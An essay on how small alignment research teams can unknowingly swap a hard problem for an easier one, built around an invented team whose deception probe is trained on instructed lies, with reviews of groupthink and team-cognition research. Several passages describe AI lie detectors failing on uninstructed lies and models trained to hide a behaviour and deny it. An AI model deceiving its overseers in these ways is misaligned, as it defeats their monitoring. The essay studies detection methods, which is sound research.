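# Groupthink and shared framing in small alignment research teams and communities

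## What is a problem swap, and why would others be expected to catch it?

A problem swap happens when a research team replaces the problem it meant to solve with an easier one that goes by the same name, without noticing. Collaborators, reviewers and online readers should be well placed to notice the swap, since they did not make it. But they may share the team's framing, meaning its way of stating the problem, which determines what counts as part of the problem, what counts as progress and what people can ignore. A reader who accepts the framing will check the work against the easier problem and may well find it sound.

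AI alignment research broadly tries to make AI systems do what people want. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, find three aims under that name: that a system carries out its tasks reliably, that its use does not worsen harmful social trends, and that a highly capable system does not pursue goals of its own against human interests. Researchers cannot test the last aim directly. As Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, nobody can safely put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens. Researchers therefore use proxies, measurable things that stand in for what they care about. They give models honesty tests, train small models to misbehave and then study them, or check a model's internal states for signs of lying. Someone then has to judge how far the result carries over, which is hard to do well.

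Research on groups offers several reasons why nobody might object to a swap. Groupthink is Irving Janis's term for what happens when a group's striving for agreement crowds out critical examination of its plans. His 1972 definition, reprinted by Simply Psychology, ties it to cohesive groups. A shared mental model is a common picture of the task and the team that members use to coordinate. Intellectual homophily is people's tendency to work with, read and recruit those who already think as they do, and it could spread one framing well beyond a single team.

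### The error of the third kind

Statisticians worried about solving the wrong problem long before alignment research existed. They call a false alarm an error of the first kind and a missed effect an error of the second kind. In *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, Kimball (1957) added a third kind, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem", and thought that consultants made this error in good faith and more often than anyone realised. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, defined the error as the probability that a solver has dealt with the wrong problem instead of the right one. They proposed to work out that probability by varying how one conceives the problem and seeing how the value changes. This method requires more than one conception of the problem, so a group with a single framing can't use it.

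The wrong problem often closely resembles the right one, so the mistake can survive a lot of checking. Hand (1994), in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, accused many statisticians of pursuing "mathematically tractable alternatives" to the question a researcher needs to ask. In one of Hand's examples, the question is which of two treatments is better. This usually means whether a future patient would score higher on treatment A than the same patient would on treatment B. The Wilcoxon test, a standard method for comparing two separate groups, instead tests whether a random patient on A is likely to outscore a different random patient on B.

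The two can disagree, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there are three equally common types of patient. The first would score 2 on A and 1 on B, the second 4 on A and 3 on B, and the third 0 on A and 5 on B. Two of the three types do better on A. But if we pair every A score with every B score, A is higher in only three of the nine pairs, so the test would favour B. Both calculations are correct, and both are described as finding the better treatment.

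The easier question can also look like the more rigorous one. John Tukey warned in *The Future of Data Analysis* (1962) that the right question is often vague, whereas the wrong one "can always be made precise". The person who changes the question may also not notice doing so. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Our Minds Swap Out Hard Questions For Easy Ones*, holds that people facing a difficult question often answer an easier one, "usually without noticing the substitution". Kahneman was describing quick intuitive judgement, so applying his point to months of work by a team is only an analogy.

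A problem swap is narrower than an error of the third kind, which is solving the wrong problem. To identify such an error, one has to know which problem was the right one, and Mitroff and Silvers, in *Dirty Rotten Strategies*, doubt that anybody can be sure of that. Identifying a swap only requires comparing the problem the team solved with the one it set out to solve.

### The detector team

An invented team of four researchers, whose work has counterparts in real research at each step, wants to know whether a capable model deceives its overseers for its own ends. They start with a definition close to the one in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), which defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome.

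The team plans to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations and gives each answer a score. The probe needs labelled examples, but the researchers have no recordings of a model scheming against its overseers, so they make their own examples. They ask a model factual questions, sometimes instructing it to lie, and label the instructed lies "deceptive" and the true answers "honest". The probe classifies 96% of the answers to new questions correctly, and the team reports this result as deception detection.

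| Stage of the work | What "deception" refers to |
|---|---|
| Proposal | The model misleads its overseers for its own ends |
| Training data | The model says something false because a prompt told it to lie |
| Result | The probe tells such lies from true answers 96% of the time |
| Title and abstract | Whatever the reader takes the word to mean, most likely the sense in the proposal |

The problem changed when the researchers labelled the data. In these conversations, the model had no known goals of its own and was doing what the prompt asked. Every later step can be faultless. A careful colleague could rerun the code, check that no test question had leaked into the training set, try a second model and get 96% again. None of those checks tests whether the label is right, and the label doesn't seem to need checking because the spreadsheet column is already headed "deceptive".

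A probe trained on instructed lies might also detect strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues don't rule that out. They object that nobody can currently test it, because researchers lack examples that anyone can confidently call strategic deception. The limited evidence on related questions gives reason for caution.

If every lie follows an instruction to lie and no true answer does, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the instruction rather than the lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined eight existing probes using tests that separate truth from the features usually found with it. In one test, the model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer appears in round brackets, against the instruction, while a false answer of 11 appears in square ones. A probe that tracks obedience rather than truth will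 mistake the false answer for the true one. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests of this sort.

The closest real parallel to the invented team's result comes from Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. Their detector had overall scores of 0.94 and 0.98 on two models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then separated the deceptive answers that the models had been instructed to give from those produced without such an instruction. Only 271 of 2,979 were uninstructed for the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 for the larger, so they hardly affected the overall scores. The researchers measured how often the detector rated an example's deceptive answer as more suspicious than its truthful one. This rate was between 0.90 and 1.00 for instructed deception, but between 0.53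 and 0.72 for uninstructed deception. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged 9% of the uninstructed lies on the smaller model and 2% on the larger.

Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. They relied on omission or euphemism, and in some the damaging fact was almost as plain as in the truthful answer. That caution is fair, but a reader could learn very little about the uninstructed lies from a single accuracy figure based mostly on instructed ones, and the invented team has only a single figure.

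### When an easier problem is not a swap

Researchers choose easier problems all the time, and should. This becomes a problem swap when the choice goes unnoticed and the conclusion is still about the original problem.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, also worked with substitutes for the thing they cared about. They write that the field lacks real examples of highly capable misaligned models and explain what their tests stand in for. Besides testing prompted lies, they trained 13 models to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked, then checked each model's written reasoning to confirm that it knew the denial was false. Three detectors that read internal activations or word probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, where 0.5 is again chance, and 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained-in lies. A fourth, which read the written reasoning, reached 0.82, which the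 researchers attribute partly to how they chose the models. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, and because they show each step, readers can dispute any of them.

Researchers can also be honest about a swap by changing the name along with the problem. Smith and colleagues discuss work that aims to detect lying, meaning a model stating what it believes to be false, rather than strategic deception. They think detecting lies has its own difficulties, but the different name keeps it from being mistaken for detecting strategic deception. Jha and colleagues similarly recommend that the whole field use separate terms for the ideal of alignment and the proxies researchers use in experiments.

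The invented team could have called its paper a study of instructed lies and argued that the result should carry over to deception. If that argument had turned out wrong, the team would have made an ordinary mistake about a proxy, and others could have challenged it because the argument was in the paper. If the four had known that the result did not bear on their original question and kept the title anyway, that would have been misrepresentation, not a problem swap. A swap can also happen gradually, when a team states a limitation plainly in its first paper, mentions it briefly in the second and has forgotten it by the third.

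### How such errors come to light

Kimball's cases show why one might expect other people to catch a problem swap. In one, an engineer brought a statistician a list of 19 particle sizes and asked how to estimate their average and spread, given that the method could not detect particles below a certain size. The statistician gave him a paper on exactly that problem. But the 19 numbers were cut-off points, and the engineer had actually measured the percentage of material above each one. The mistake surfaced when a figure in the engineer's calculation fell far outside the table in the paper, and the engineer went back for a longer conversation. In another case, a researcher telephoned a statistician friend to ask how to compare two correlations and got an answer that was correct for independent ones. When the researcher later thanked him at a seminar, the statistician learned that both correlations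 involved the same variable and so were not independent.

Luck played a large part in both. The errors came out when two people who knew different things compared notes, and Kimball blamed such errors on the failure to do so earlier. The detector team has less to help it find its error. Its 96% is what everyone hoped for, so there is no number outside a table to prompt a check. A chance talk with a colleague who builds detectors the same way may tell the four nothing new. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process*, an article on management consulting, describes how each kind of specialist sees the same situation as a problem in their own specialty. Several specialists of one kind could then agree with each other and all be wrong.

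Most sciences are also protected by later failures. When an experiment fails, or a bridge or drug does not behave as promised, people go back to find out why. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot rely on this, because the failure that reveals an overly optimistic safety assessment could be the release of a dangerous system. The people who read and discuss the work therefore have more responsibility for catching a swap early.

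### Three ways to miss it

Those people can fail in different ways, and the detector team can illustrate each.

Perhaps nobody notices the swap because all four researchers, and everyone who reads their draft, assume that "deception" in this kind of work means instructed lies. Urging them to speak up would not help, since none of them has any doubts. They need someone who states the problem differently, or a test they would not have thought of within their shared framing, such as one using lies that no prompt asked for.

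Someone may also notice the swap and say nothing. The newest of the four members might see that every lie in the data follows an instruction, but assume that the other three settled the matter months ago. The team then already has the knowledge it needs, and bringing in an outsider would be a roundabout way of getting it. Asking members about their doubts, or making doubts easier to express, would help.

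A team may also hear the objection and not act on it. For example, a reviewer writes that a model which lies on request is not deceiving anybody. The researchers thank the reviewer, add a sentence on limitations and keep the title. If a second reviewer raised the same objection, they might just add another sentence. The remedy therefore has to affect the decision directly, for instance through an editor or funder who will not accept the claim until the team has either answered the objection or changed the wording.

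A reader catches a swap only if they notice it, they speak up, and the team acts on what they say. The chance of a catch is therefore the chance of each step, given the steps before it, multiplied together. Suppose, for illustration, that these chances are 10%, 50% and 50%. The reader then catches one swap in forty. Making it perfectly safe to speak up would at best raise that to one in twenty, while a reader certain to notice the swap would catch one in four. If the chance of noticing were 90% and the chance of speaking up were 10%, making it safer to speak up would help more than making swaps easier to notice.

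## Does groupthink explain it?

Groupthink is the best-known explanation for why a close group overlooks flaws in its own plans. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) and a revised edition of 1982, the psychologist Irving Janis described it as a specific causal chain, in which a group's circumstances shape how its members treat doubts, and this leads to a bad decision. Researchers have since tested many of the links, with mixed results.

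### Janis's chain of causes

*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out Janis's model, which begins with cohesion. Janis thought groupthink needed at least a moderately cohesive group, but that cohesion alone would not produce it. Other conditions concern how the group works: outside experts have no access to it, the leader pushes a preferred answer, nobody follows a set procedure for comparing options, or members have similar backgrounds and beliefs. The rest concern stress: members face a threat and see little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's, or recent failures have lowered their self-esteem.

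Under these conditions, members start to care more about agreeing than about getting the decision right, and eight symptoms appear. Members think the group cannot fail and that its cause is morally right. They explain away warnings and hold stereotyped views of outsiders. They keep their own doubts quiet, take others' silence for agreement, and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the rest.

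The group's decision-making then suffers. It considers too few options and too few of its objectives. It doesn't examine the risks of its favourite option or reconsider the ones it rejected. It searches poorly for information, favours facts that support its preference and makes no plan for what to do if its choice fails. These defects make a bad outcome more likely, though not certain.

Janis drew all this from historical cases. One was the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which President Kennedy and his advisers approved in 1961 and which failed within days. Janis grouped it with American decisions about Pearl Harbor, North Korea and Vietnam, and contrasted these with two decisions he admired, the Marshall Plan and Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) recounts that Janis used the contrast to identify the symptoms and some of their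 causes. Janis later studied the Watergate cover-up and added similarity of members and stress to the list of conditions.

One weakness of this method is that people who know a decision ended badly tend to find fault with how the group made it. Aldag and Fuller cite an experiment in which people told that a group had performed poorly were more likely to report problems such as members being unwilling to listen to each other. The historical record has also changed. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) lists a study in which Kramer examined declassified documents on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam and found signs of political calculation, which can occur without groupthink.

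Esser reports that McCauley found groupthink even in part of the missile crisis, which Janis used as an example of a good decision. McCauley split the crisis into two decisions. Kennedy's group first agreed quickly that it needed a tough military response, which McCauley classed as groupthink. It then carefully compared the possible military responses and chose a naval blockade. A group can evidently compare options thoroughly after barely discussing how to state the problem, and a research team is in much the same position after a problem swap.

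### What the tests found

Few researchers had tested the model when Park wrote *A Review of research on Groupthink* (1990). Park found that the existing studies covered only some of the model's variables and had measurement problems. In 1998, Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies. In a typical study, small groups of students discussed a made-up case for 20 to 40 minutes while the experimenter varied one or two of Janis's conditions.

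These tests gave little support to cohesion, which Janis considered the most important condition. Flowers compared groups of friends with groups of strangers and found no effect of cohesion. Leana found that students who had worked together for 15 weeks held back less information than strangers did, the opposite of what Janis predicted. Esser also reports that Mullen and colleagues statistically combined nine laboratory studies and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. Their data did not rule out that cohesion does harm in large groups when it is based on personal liking.

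The results for leadership were more consistent. In the experiments by Flowers and by Leana, groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions. In Leana's experiment, these groups also tended to accept the leader's solution, although their members privately agreed with it less. Ahlfinger and Esser, in *Testing the groupthink model* (2001), found that groups whose leaders promoted their own solution discussed fewer facts, decided faster and showed more symptoms of groupthink. The members' predisposition to conform made no difference. Aldag and Fuller warn against making too much of such findings, because a group whose leader discourages discussion of alternatives will, almost by definition, discuss few of them.

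Park (2000), in *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables*, tried to test all 24 variables in the groupthink model. According to Rose, 64 groups of four students took part in a 50-minute exercise, and the results confirmed only two of 23 predictions. The students' decisions had no serious consequences, so this may not have been a fair test of a theory about how presidents make decisions about war.

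Studies of real decisions avoid that objection. Tetlock and colleagues rated ten historical cases using books and articles about them, and their ratings agreed with Janis on which of his original seven cases involved groupthink. Esser reports that faults in organisation and procedure predicted the striving for agreement, while cohesion and stress were only weakly linked to it. Herek, Janis and Huth examined 19 international crises and found worse outcomes where the decision process had more defects. The last step in Janis's model, from a defective decision process to a bad outcome, therefore has some support, but these researchers relied on accounts by people who mostly knew how the decisions had turned out.

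### Cohesion under threat

The poor results for cohesion might mean that experimenters had not produced the conditions Janis had in mind. Friends who meet for an experiment may not think of themselves as a group, and an imaginary business crisis doesn't threaten them. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues tried to fix both problems in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992).

In their first experiment, 180 students worked in groups of three. Half the groups received a group name and name tags, and spent five minutes listing what they had in common. The others had no name and listed their differences. To create a threat, the experimenters pointed a video camera at half the groups and said they would use the tapes of badly functioning groups in training classes. Each group then read about a team that assembled car instrument panels. Its output had fallen because work kept piling up at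 the station of an ageing worker named Joe. Coders scored the groups' solutions from 1 to 7. Hiring extra workers, when none were available, earned 1. Moving Joe elsewhere, the most popular kind of answer, earned 3, and rotating everyone between stations each hour earned 7.

| Average solution score | Low threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 |

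Cohesive groups under threat did poorly, as Janis would expect. They scored significantly lower than threatened groups with low cohesion, although the difference between them and cohesive groups without a threat could have been due to chance. But groups with neither cohesion nor threat did just as badly, so groupthink was at most one cause of poor solutions.

If Janis was right, the symptoms should also have been strongest in the cohesive, threatened groups, but they were not. Members of cohesive groups reported slightly less discomfort about raising disagreements than members of other groups (1.64 against 1.99 on a seven-point scale). The number of alternatives that members listed hardly varied. Turner and colleagues reasonably point out that people affected by groupthink might not recognise or admit it, but this also makes the theory harder to test with questionnaires.

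A second experiment, with 72 students, tested whether the name tags and lists had made groups more cohesive. They had, according to two established scales, but the measure from the first experiment again showed no difference.

The third experiment tested whether the solutions were poor because members were protecting the group's image. All 41 groups were cohesive this time. The experimenters told the threatened groups that black squares would hide their faces on the tape, so that the embarrassment would fall on the group more than on any individual. Threatened groups averaged 2.17, against 3.66 for groups without a threat. Some threatened groups also worked with music playing, which the experimenters said would probably harm their performance, although a trial with 40 groups had found that it made no difference. With this excuse, threatened groups averaged 3.68.

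This result suggests that a group may handle a difficult problem better when failure would not reflect on its competence. Turner and colleagues add that outside experts or an appointed devil's advocate could make matters worse if they increase the threat to the group's image. Still, the evidence comes from students who spent about half an hour on a problem that someone else had written. A research team works for months or years and states its own problem, so it has far more opportunity to change the problem without noticing.

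### A theory with little support

Aldag and Fuller concluded that no study had fully tested the model or produced results entirely consistent with it. They thought people accepted groupthink largely because it was intuitively appealing. Readers remember a vivid fiasco, and someone who sees a few symptoms in a group may assume it has the others. Five years later, Fuller and Aldag called groupthink "a compelling myth" in an article that Rose quotes.

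Their 1993 article was more favorable, crediting Janis with getting researchers to study how groups go wrong and with identifying variables worth testing. It compared the model to Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which stimulated much research but gained little empirical support. Esser likewise defends groupthink mainly as a source of ideas, most of which nobody had yet tested.

That defence justifies using groupthink to come up with hypotheses, but not to explain what happened in a particular team. In a 1989 passage quoted by Aldag and Fuller, Janis wrote that a few symptoms were not enough for such an explanation, and that an investigator should find practically all of them, along with the conditions that lead to groupthink and the defects that follow. Few people who accuse a field of groupthink, as critics of research on AI scheming have done, attempt anything like this.

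In a 2005 article, *So Right It's Wrong*, the psychologist Robert Baron accepted that research had largely failed to support the model's more ambitious predictions. But as Rose reports, he held that groupthink occurs in a far wider range of groups than Janis had envisioned. On this view, members of ordinary groups keep doubts to themselves and overestimate how much they agree, even without the special conditions that Janis listed.

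If Baron is right, the disappointing experiments make more sense, because comparing cohesive groups with less cohesive ones will reveal little if both show the symptoms. Blaming groupthink for a particular failure also becomes much harder. Suppose an investigator finds that members of the detector team kept quiet about some of their doubts. Members of a successful team might have done the same, so the investigator would need to compare the two teams before concluding that silence caused the problem swap.

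### How denial can spread

Janis described people explaining away warnings. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) uses a mathematical model to explain why several intelligent people would all do this with a warning that each of them has seen. In the model, nobody bullies anyone or copies anyone else's opinion.

Members of a group work on a joint project and all receive the same good or bad news about it. Each then decides whether to carry on, which takes effort. The project pays off or does damage only later, and until then members feel hope or dread in proportion to what they expect. A member who hears bad news can either accept it and stop, or deny it, feel some hope and carry on.

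A member's eventual payoff is θ[αe + (1 − α)ē], where θ is the value of the project and α is the weight of the member's own choice. That choice, e, is 1 if the member carries on and 0 if not, and ē is the share of the other members who carry on. The lower α is, the more each member's payoff depends on what the others choose.

To see how denial spreads, take four researchers who share credit and blame equally, so that α is a quarter. Each one's payoff is then θ times the share of the whole team that carries on. The following numbers are invented:

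- Carrying on costs a member 4 in effort.
- After good news θ is 40, and after bad news it is −40.
- At the start, good news had a probability of 80%.
- Each unit of expected gain or loss brings 0.3 units of hope or dread.

Suppose first that bad news arrives and the other three members accept it and stop working. A member who also stops gets 0. A member who denies the news and carries on alone loses 4 through effort and later another 10, a quarter of 40. Until then, this member believes the project is worth 40, which brings 12 units of hope. That is less than the 14 lost, so the member is better off accepting the news.

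Now suppose the other three deny the news and carry on. The member loses 30 from their work whatever the member does, and facing this brings 9 units of dread. Denial still brings a loss of 14. It also brings less hope than before, because people who habitually deny bad news can't fully trust their own optimism. The member falls back on the original odds and expects 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 40 = 24, which brings 7.2 units of hope. But going from 9 units of dread to 7.2 of hope is an improvement of 16.2, which is more than the loss of 14, so the member joins in the denial.

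Both patterns are stable. Each member ends up with 0 if everyone faces the news and with −4 − 40 + 7.2 = −36.8 if everyone denies it. The second result is much worse, but a member who alone faced the news would get −30 − 9 = −39. A researcher working alone would bear the entire loss of 40 and would not accept a total loss of 44 in exchange for 12 units of hope.

More generally, let q be the initial chance of good news, and θ_H and θ_L the project's value after good and bad news. Both patterns can be stable if (1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) is less than (1 − α)(−θ_L). In the example, the two sides are 16 and 30. The weight on hope and dread must also be between about 0.26 and 0.35 in the example. Below that range everyone faces the news, and above it everyone denies it.

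Denial spreads in this example because carrying on after bad news hurts the others. If carrying on helps them instead, each person's denial gives the others less reason for theirs. If θ is 8 after bad news and the other numbers stay the same, denial still improves a member's feelings by 12 when the other three stop. When they carry on, their work will bring the member a gain of 6, so the truth is less unpleasant and denial improves the member's feelings by only about 8.3. With these numbers all four still deny the news, but the team benefits, since each member gets 8 for an effort of 4. Bénabou calls this group morale, to distinguish it from groupthink.

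Bénabou's model also defines cohesion more clearly. A group is cohesive if its members share a fate and have few ways to leave, whether or not they like each other. This may help explain why experiments with groups of friends found so little. Turner and colleagues came closer to creating a shared fate, since a bad tape would have embarrassed all three members of a group.

Experiments support the model's assumption that people resist bad news. Bénabou cites two studies in which people learned how they ranked on an IQ test and adjusted their beliefs too little when the news was bad. The housing bubble before the 2008 financial crisis also provides suggestive evidence. Mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries, although they might have been expected to know better. But Bénabou acknowledges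 that nobody had formally studied this kind of denial across a whole firm or market. The model shows how denial could spread among reasonable people, but not how often it does.

### Which parts fit a swapped problem

Groupthink fits best when someone has noticed the swap and said nothing, as the newest member of the detector team might. That is self-censorship, and the others may take the silence for agreement. Given the evidence, an investigator should ask whether a senior researcher announced a preferred dataset before anyone else spoke, and worry less about how well the four get on.

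Bénabou's model fits better when the team has heard an objection and carried on regardless. By the time a reviewer objects, the four may have a second paper and a grant application that depend on the first, and their reputations are tied together. Each new use of the 96% figure gives them all more to lose and makes the objection harder to face. Bénabou also analyses a version in which people avoid information before it arrives, and this avoidance can spread in a similar way. The detector team, for example, might never get round to testing the probe on lies the model tells without being prompted to lie.

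Neither Janis's account nor Bénabou's fits well when nobody has noticed a problem. In Bénabou's model, denial starts with bad news that everybody has seen, whereas the detector team has seen only a 96% success rate. Janis's symptoms mostly describe what people do with doubts and warnings, and the team's four members have none. Experiments on pooling information suggest that a doubt can also fail to reach the group without anybody suppressing it.

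Groupthink may change what people believe as well as what they say. Esser reports that McCauley analysed six groupthink decisions and found that members had come to accept the group's view in four of them. In the other two, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, they had gone along without being privately convinced. A researcher could likewise join the detector team with doubts and lose them over several months. But if all four team members already counted instructed lies as "deception" when they met, the group didn't need to change anybody's mind. Four strangers with the same training could have labelled the data the same way while working separately.

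Two of Janis's conditions, isolation from outside experts and similarity of members, still matter in that case, but for a different reason. They make it less likely that anyone will state the problem differently, even if members feel no pressure to agree. Aldag and Fuller came close to this point. Their broader model of group problem-solving added a step Janis had left out, defining the problem explicitly, and they warned that a group which neglects it may commit an "error of the third kind", solving the wrong problem.

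An investigator could try to tell these cases apart by asking each member privately, before any discussion, what the labels in the dataset measure and what would show them to be wrong. If members express doubts that never came up in meetings, groupthink is a plausible explanation. If they express none, the investigator could check their early notes and messages, since people who have talked themselves out of a worry may have written it down first. If those show no doubts either, the investigator should look for the cause in what the four believed when they started.

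## Why can a team that works well together all miss the same thing?

If the detector team's members shared a definition of deception from the start, working together would have been easier, since nobody had to explain the labels. Studies of shared mental models mostly find that teams do better when their members picture the work the same way. They offer much less evidence on what happens when the shared picture is wrong, and very little on teams that choose their own problem.

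### How researchers measure a shared picture

According to *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010), Cannon-Bowers and Salas introduced the idea of shared mental models in 1990 to explain how expert teams coordinate without talking. If two people understand a task the same way, each can predict what the other will need and have it ready. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* distinguishes models of teamwork, which cover the members and how they interact, from models of the task, which cover procedures, equipment and constraints. A problem swap involves the task model.

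To measure a task model, researchers first analyse the task and list its main concepts. For a flight simulator game, these might include altitude, airspeed and fuel. Each team member then fills in a grid, rating how closely each pair of concepts is related, which takes 45 ratings for ten concepts. The researchers compare the members' ratings either by correlating them or with software such as Pathfinder, which turns each person's ratings into a network of linked concepts and calculates how much the networks overlap.

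Other researchers ask members to arrange actions on a map, sort cards or rate their agreement with statements about the task. Across 23 studies, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that teams with shared models tended to perform better, whichever method researchers used. Shared models also predicted how well members worked together, but only when the method captured how members connect the concepts.

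The result is usually a number for how similar the members' pictures are, regardless of what they contain. The researchers also choose which concepts the members rate. If they left "the model's own goals" off the list when studying the detector team, the ratings couldn't show that the team had stopped thinking about those goals.

### How much sharing helps

The main evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) covered 65 studies of 3,738 groups. It examined "team cognition", which includes shared mental models and members' knowledge of who knows what. Team cognition had a correlation of 0.38 with performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Statistically, it accounted for about 14% of the differences in performance between teams. Its correlation with teamwork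 behaviour, such as planning and coordinating, was 0.43.

Cohesion and teamwork behaviour together explained 11.6% of the differences in performance. Adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%, so team cognition was not just a by-product of getting on well.

A 2017 update by Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, nearly doubled the number of studies to 128 and found similar overall correlations, 0.35 with performance and 0.38 with teamwork behaviour. In 2010, knowing who knows what had predicted performance better than shared models did (0.44 against 0.32), but in the update shared models predicted it better (0.39 against 0.29). Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that today's more specialised and scattered teams depend more on a common understanding. They may be right, but the ranking could reverse again as more studies are added.

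Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021) asked in *Conditioning team cognition* when team cognition matters most. Across 107 studies, its correlation with performance was again 0.35. They expected a higher correlation in teams with little else to hold them together, and some results fitted. The correlation was 0.41 in teams that depended heavily on outsiders and 0.32 in teams that did not. It was 0.35 in teams without a clear boss and 0.28 in teams with one. But contrary to their prediction, it was only 0.22 in teams whose members worked at different times, compared with 0.36 in the rest.

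The three results are less independent than they look, because both later analyses started from the 2010 collection of studies. They are also correlations, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus acknowledge that good teamwork can produce a shared picture as well as result from one.

Even so, research teams have good reason to want shared models. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that shared models correlated with performance at 0.52 for project teams, a category that includes research groups, 0.40 for decision-making teams, and 0.25 for teams that have to synchronise physical actions, such as combat crews. They had expected shared models to matter most for the teams that synchronise physical actions.

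Team cognition correlated more strongly with performance when people rated the performance (0.44) than when researchers used an objective measure (0.31). DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had predicted this, partly because raters may respond to signs of shared thinking as well as to results. If so, ratings will somewhat overstate the performance of teams whose members agree with each other.

### Agreeing on the wrong picture

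Similarity is how well members' pictures match each other, while accuracy is how well they match a correct picture. Researchers usually use an expert's picture as the correct one. Invented ratings from two members of the detector team, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (closely related), illustrate the difference. The expert here uses the definition of deception in the team's proposal.

| Pair of concepts | First member | Second member | Expert |
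|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lie and deception | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Deception and the model's own goals | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Deception and a high probe score | 6 | 7 | 6 |

On average, the two members are 0.7 points apart, but each is 3.3 points from the expert, so they would score high on similarity and low on accuracy. A team cannot score high on accuracy without also scoring high on similarity, because members who all closely match the expert must also be close to each other.

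Lim and Klein (2006) measured the similarity and accuracy of members' mental models in 71 combat teams. Members rated task and teamwork concepts, and expert raters at an assessment centre judged the teams' performance. Teams performed better when their members' models were more similar, and also when the models were more accurate. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found the same pattern across studies, with correlations with performance of 0.30 for similarity and 0.34 for accuracy, which are too close to show that either matters more.

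Agreement among soldiers may predict team performance partly because it tends to come with accuracy. Soldiers train for their tasks, so those who agree have often learned the same correct procedure. The correlation therefore doesn't show that agreement helps when the shared picture is wrong. Testing that would require looking separately at teams that agree closely on an inaccurate picture, which an average across all teams does not do.

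Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues describe a sales team that wants to improve its profits. Its members all regard the same minimum number as success, so they can work towards it without any roadblocks. This helps if the number is a good target. The detector team's number is the share of labelled answers that its probe gets right, and agreeing on it will get the four members to 96% sooner, even if it is a poor target.

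### Why an open problem has no answer key

Most of these studies concern teams whose goals someone else set. Niler and colleagues' examples include control-room crews at nuclear power plants, air traffic controllers, anaesthesia teams in a medical simulation, and students playing tank battles or business games. Performance might be the number of targets hit or dollars earned. If a tank crew misunderstood its objective, its score would probably fall, and the people who designed the exercise could explain why.

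In a 2022 dissertation, *Essays on Collective Creative Problem-Solving*, Ostrowski notes that many studies of problem-solving give participants a fully formed task. Such studies can show that a shared understanding helps a team reach a goal, but they can hardly show whether it stops the team from noticing that the goal has changed.

In open research, the available experts are other researchers, who have framings of their own. If the expert in the table also built detectors from instructed lies, the two members' accuracy scores would rise without any change in their work. Ostrowski imagines a similar case outside AI. A team of economists plans to offset the carbon emissions of air travel by giving efficient stoves to rural families who burn wood. Other economists review the plan and suggest useful additions, such as incentives for using the new stoves. The families then cook and heat their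 homes more, and emissions stay the same. The reviewers' expertise helps get people to use the stoves, but nobody has checked whether that would reduce emissions.

Baer, Dirks and Nickerson (2012), in *Microfoundations of Strategic Problem Formulation*, looked for a way to judge whether a business team has formulated a complex problem well. They rejected the quality of the eventual decision as a measure, because it also depends on everything the team does afterwards. They also rejected acceptability to senior managers, because people would then hold back controversial ideas. They couldn't calculate the share of possible formulations a team had found either, because the total may be unknowable.

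One way to measure how well a team formulates a problem is to count the different formulations it produces that each explain at least one symptom. A longer list makes the team more likely to find the real cause, but doesn't guarantee it. By this measure, a team that agrees on one formulation at its first meeting and never considers another does badly, even if its members work well together.

### When teammates see different problems

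Many teams start without a shared understanding of the problem. Cronin and Weingart (2007) called these differences in understanding "representational gaps." According to Baer and colleagues, the gaps arise because people formulate a problem using what they already know, so even members with identical information can see different problems. They cite a study by Dearborn and Simon in which executives looked at the same data about a company. Among those in sales, 83% identified sales as the most important problem, compared with 29% of the others.

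Teammates with such a gap are trying to solve problems that are at least partly incompatible, so one member's solution may not help another. They have trouble discussing this because they use different terms, or the same term in different senses, and leave many assumptions unstated. Closing the gap takes time that the team may not want to spend. Members who cannot understand each other may also start to distrust each other, and conflict can make them less willing to consider other views.

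If representational gaps cause friction, we can infer, though it hasn't been found directly, that a team without them also lacks the friction that might have revealed that the problem had changed. Suppose a former fraud investigator, who thinks of deception as something people do for gain, joins the detector team. When the others label a lie the model was instructed to tell "deceptive", the newcomer asks what the model stood to gain from it. The others may find the question tiresome and the project may fall behind, but they now have to discuss what the label means.

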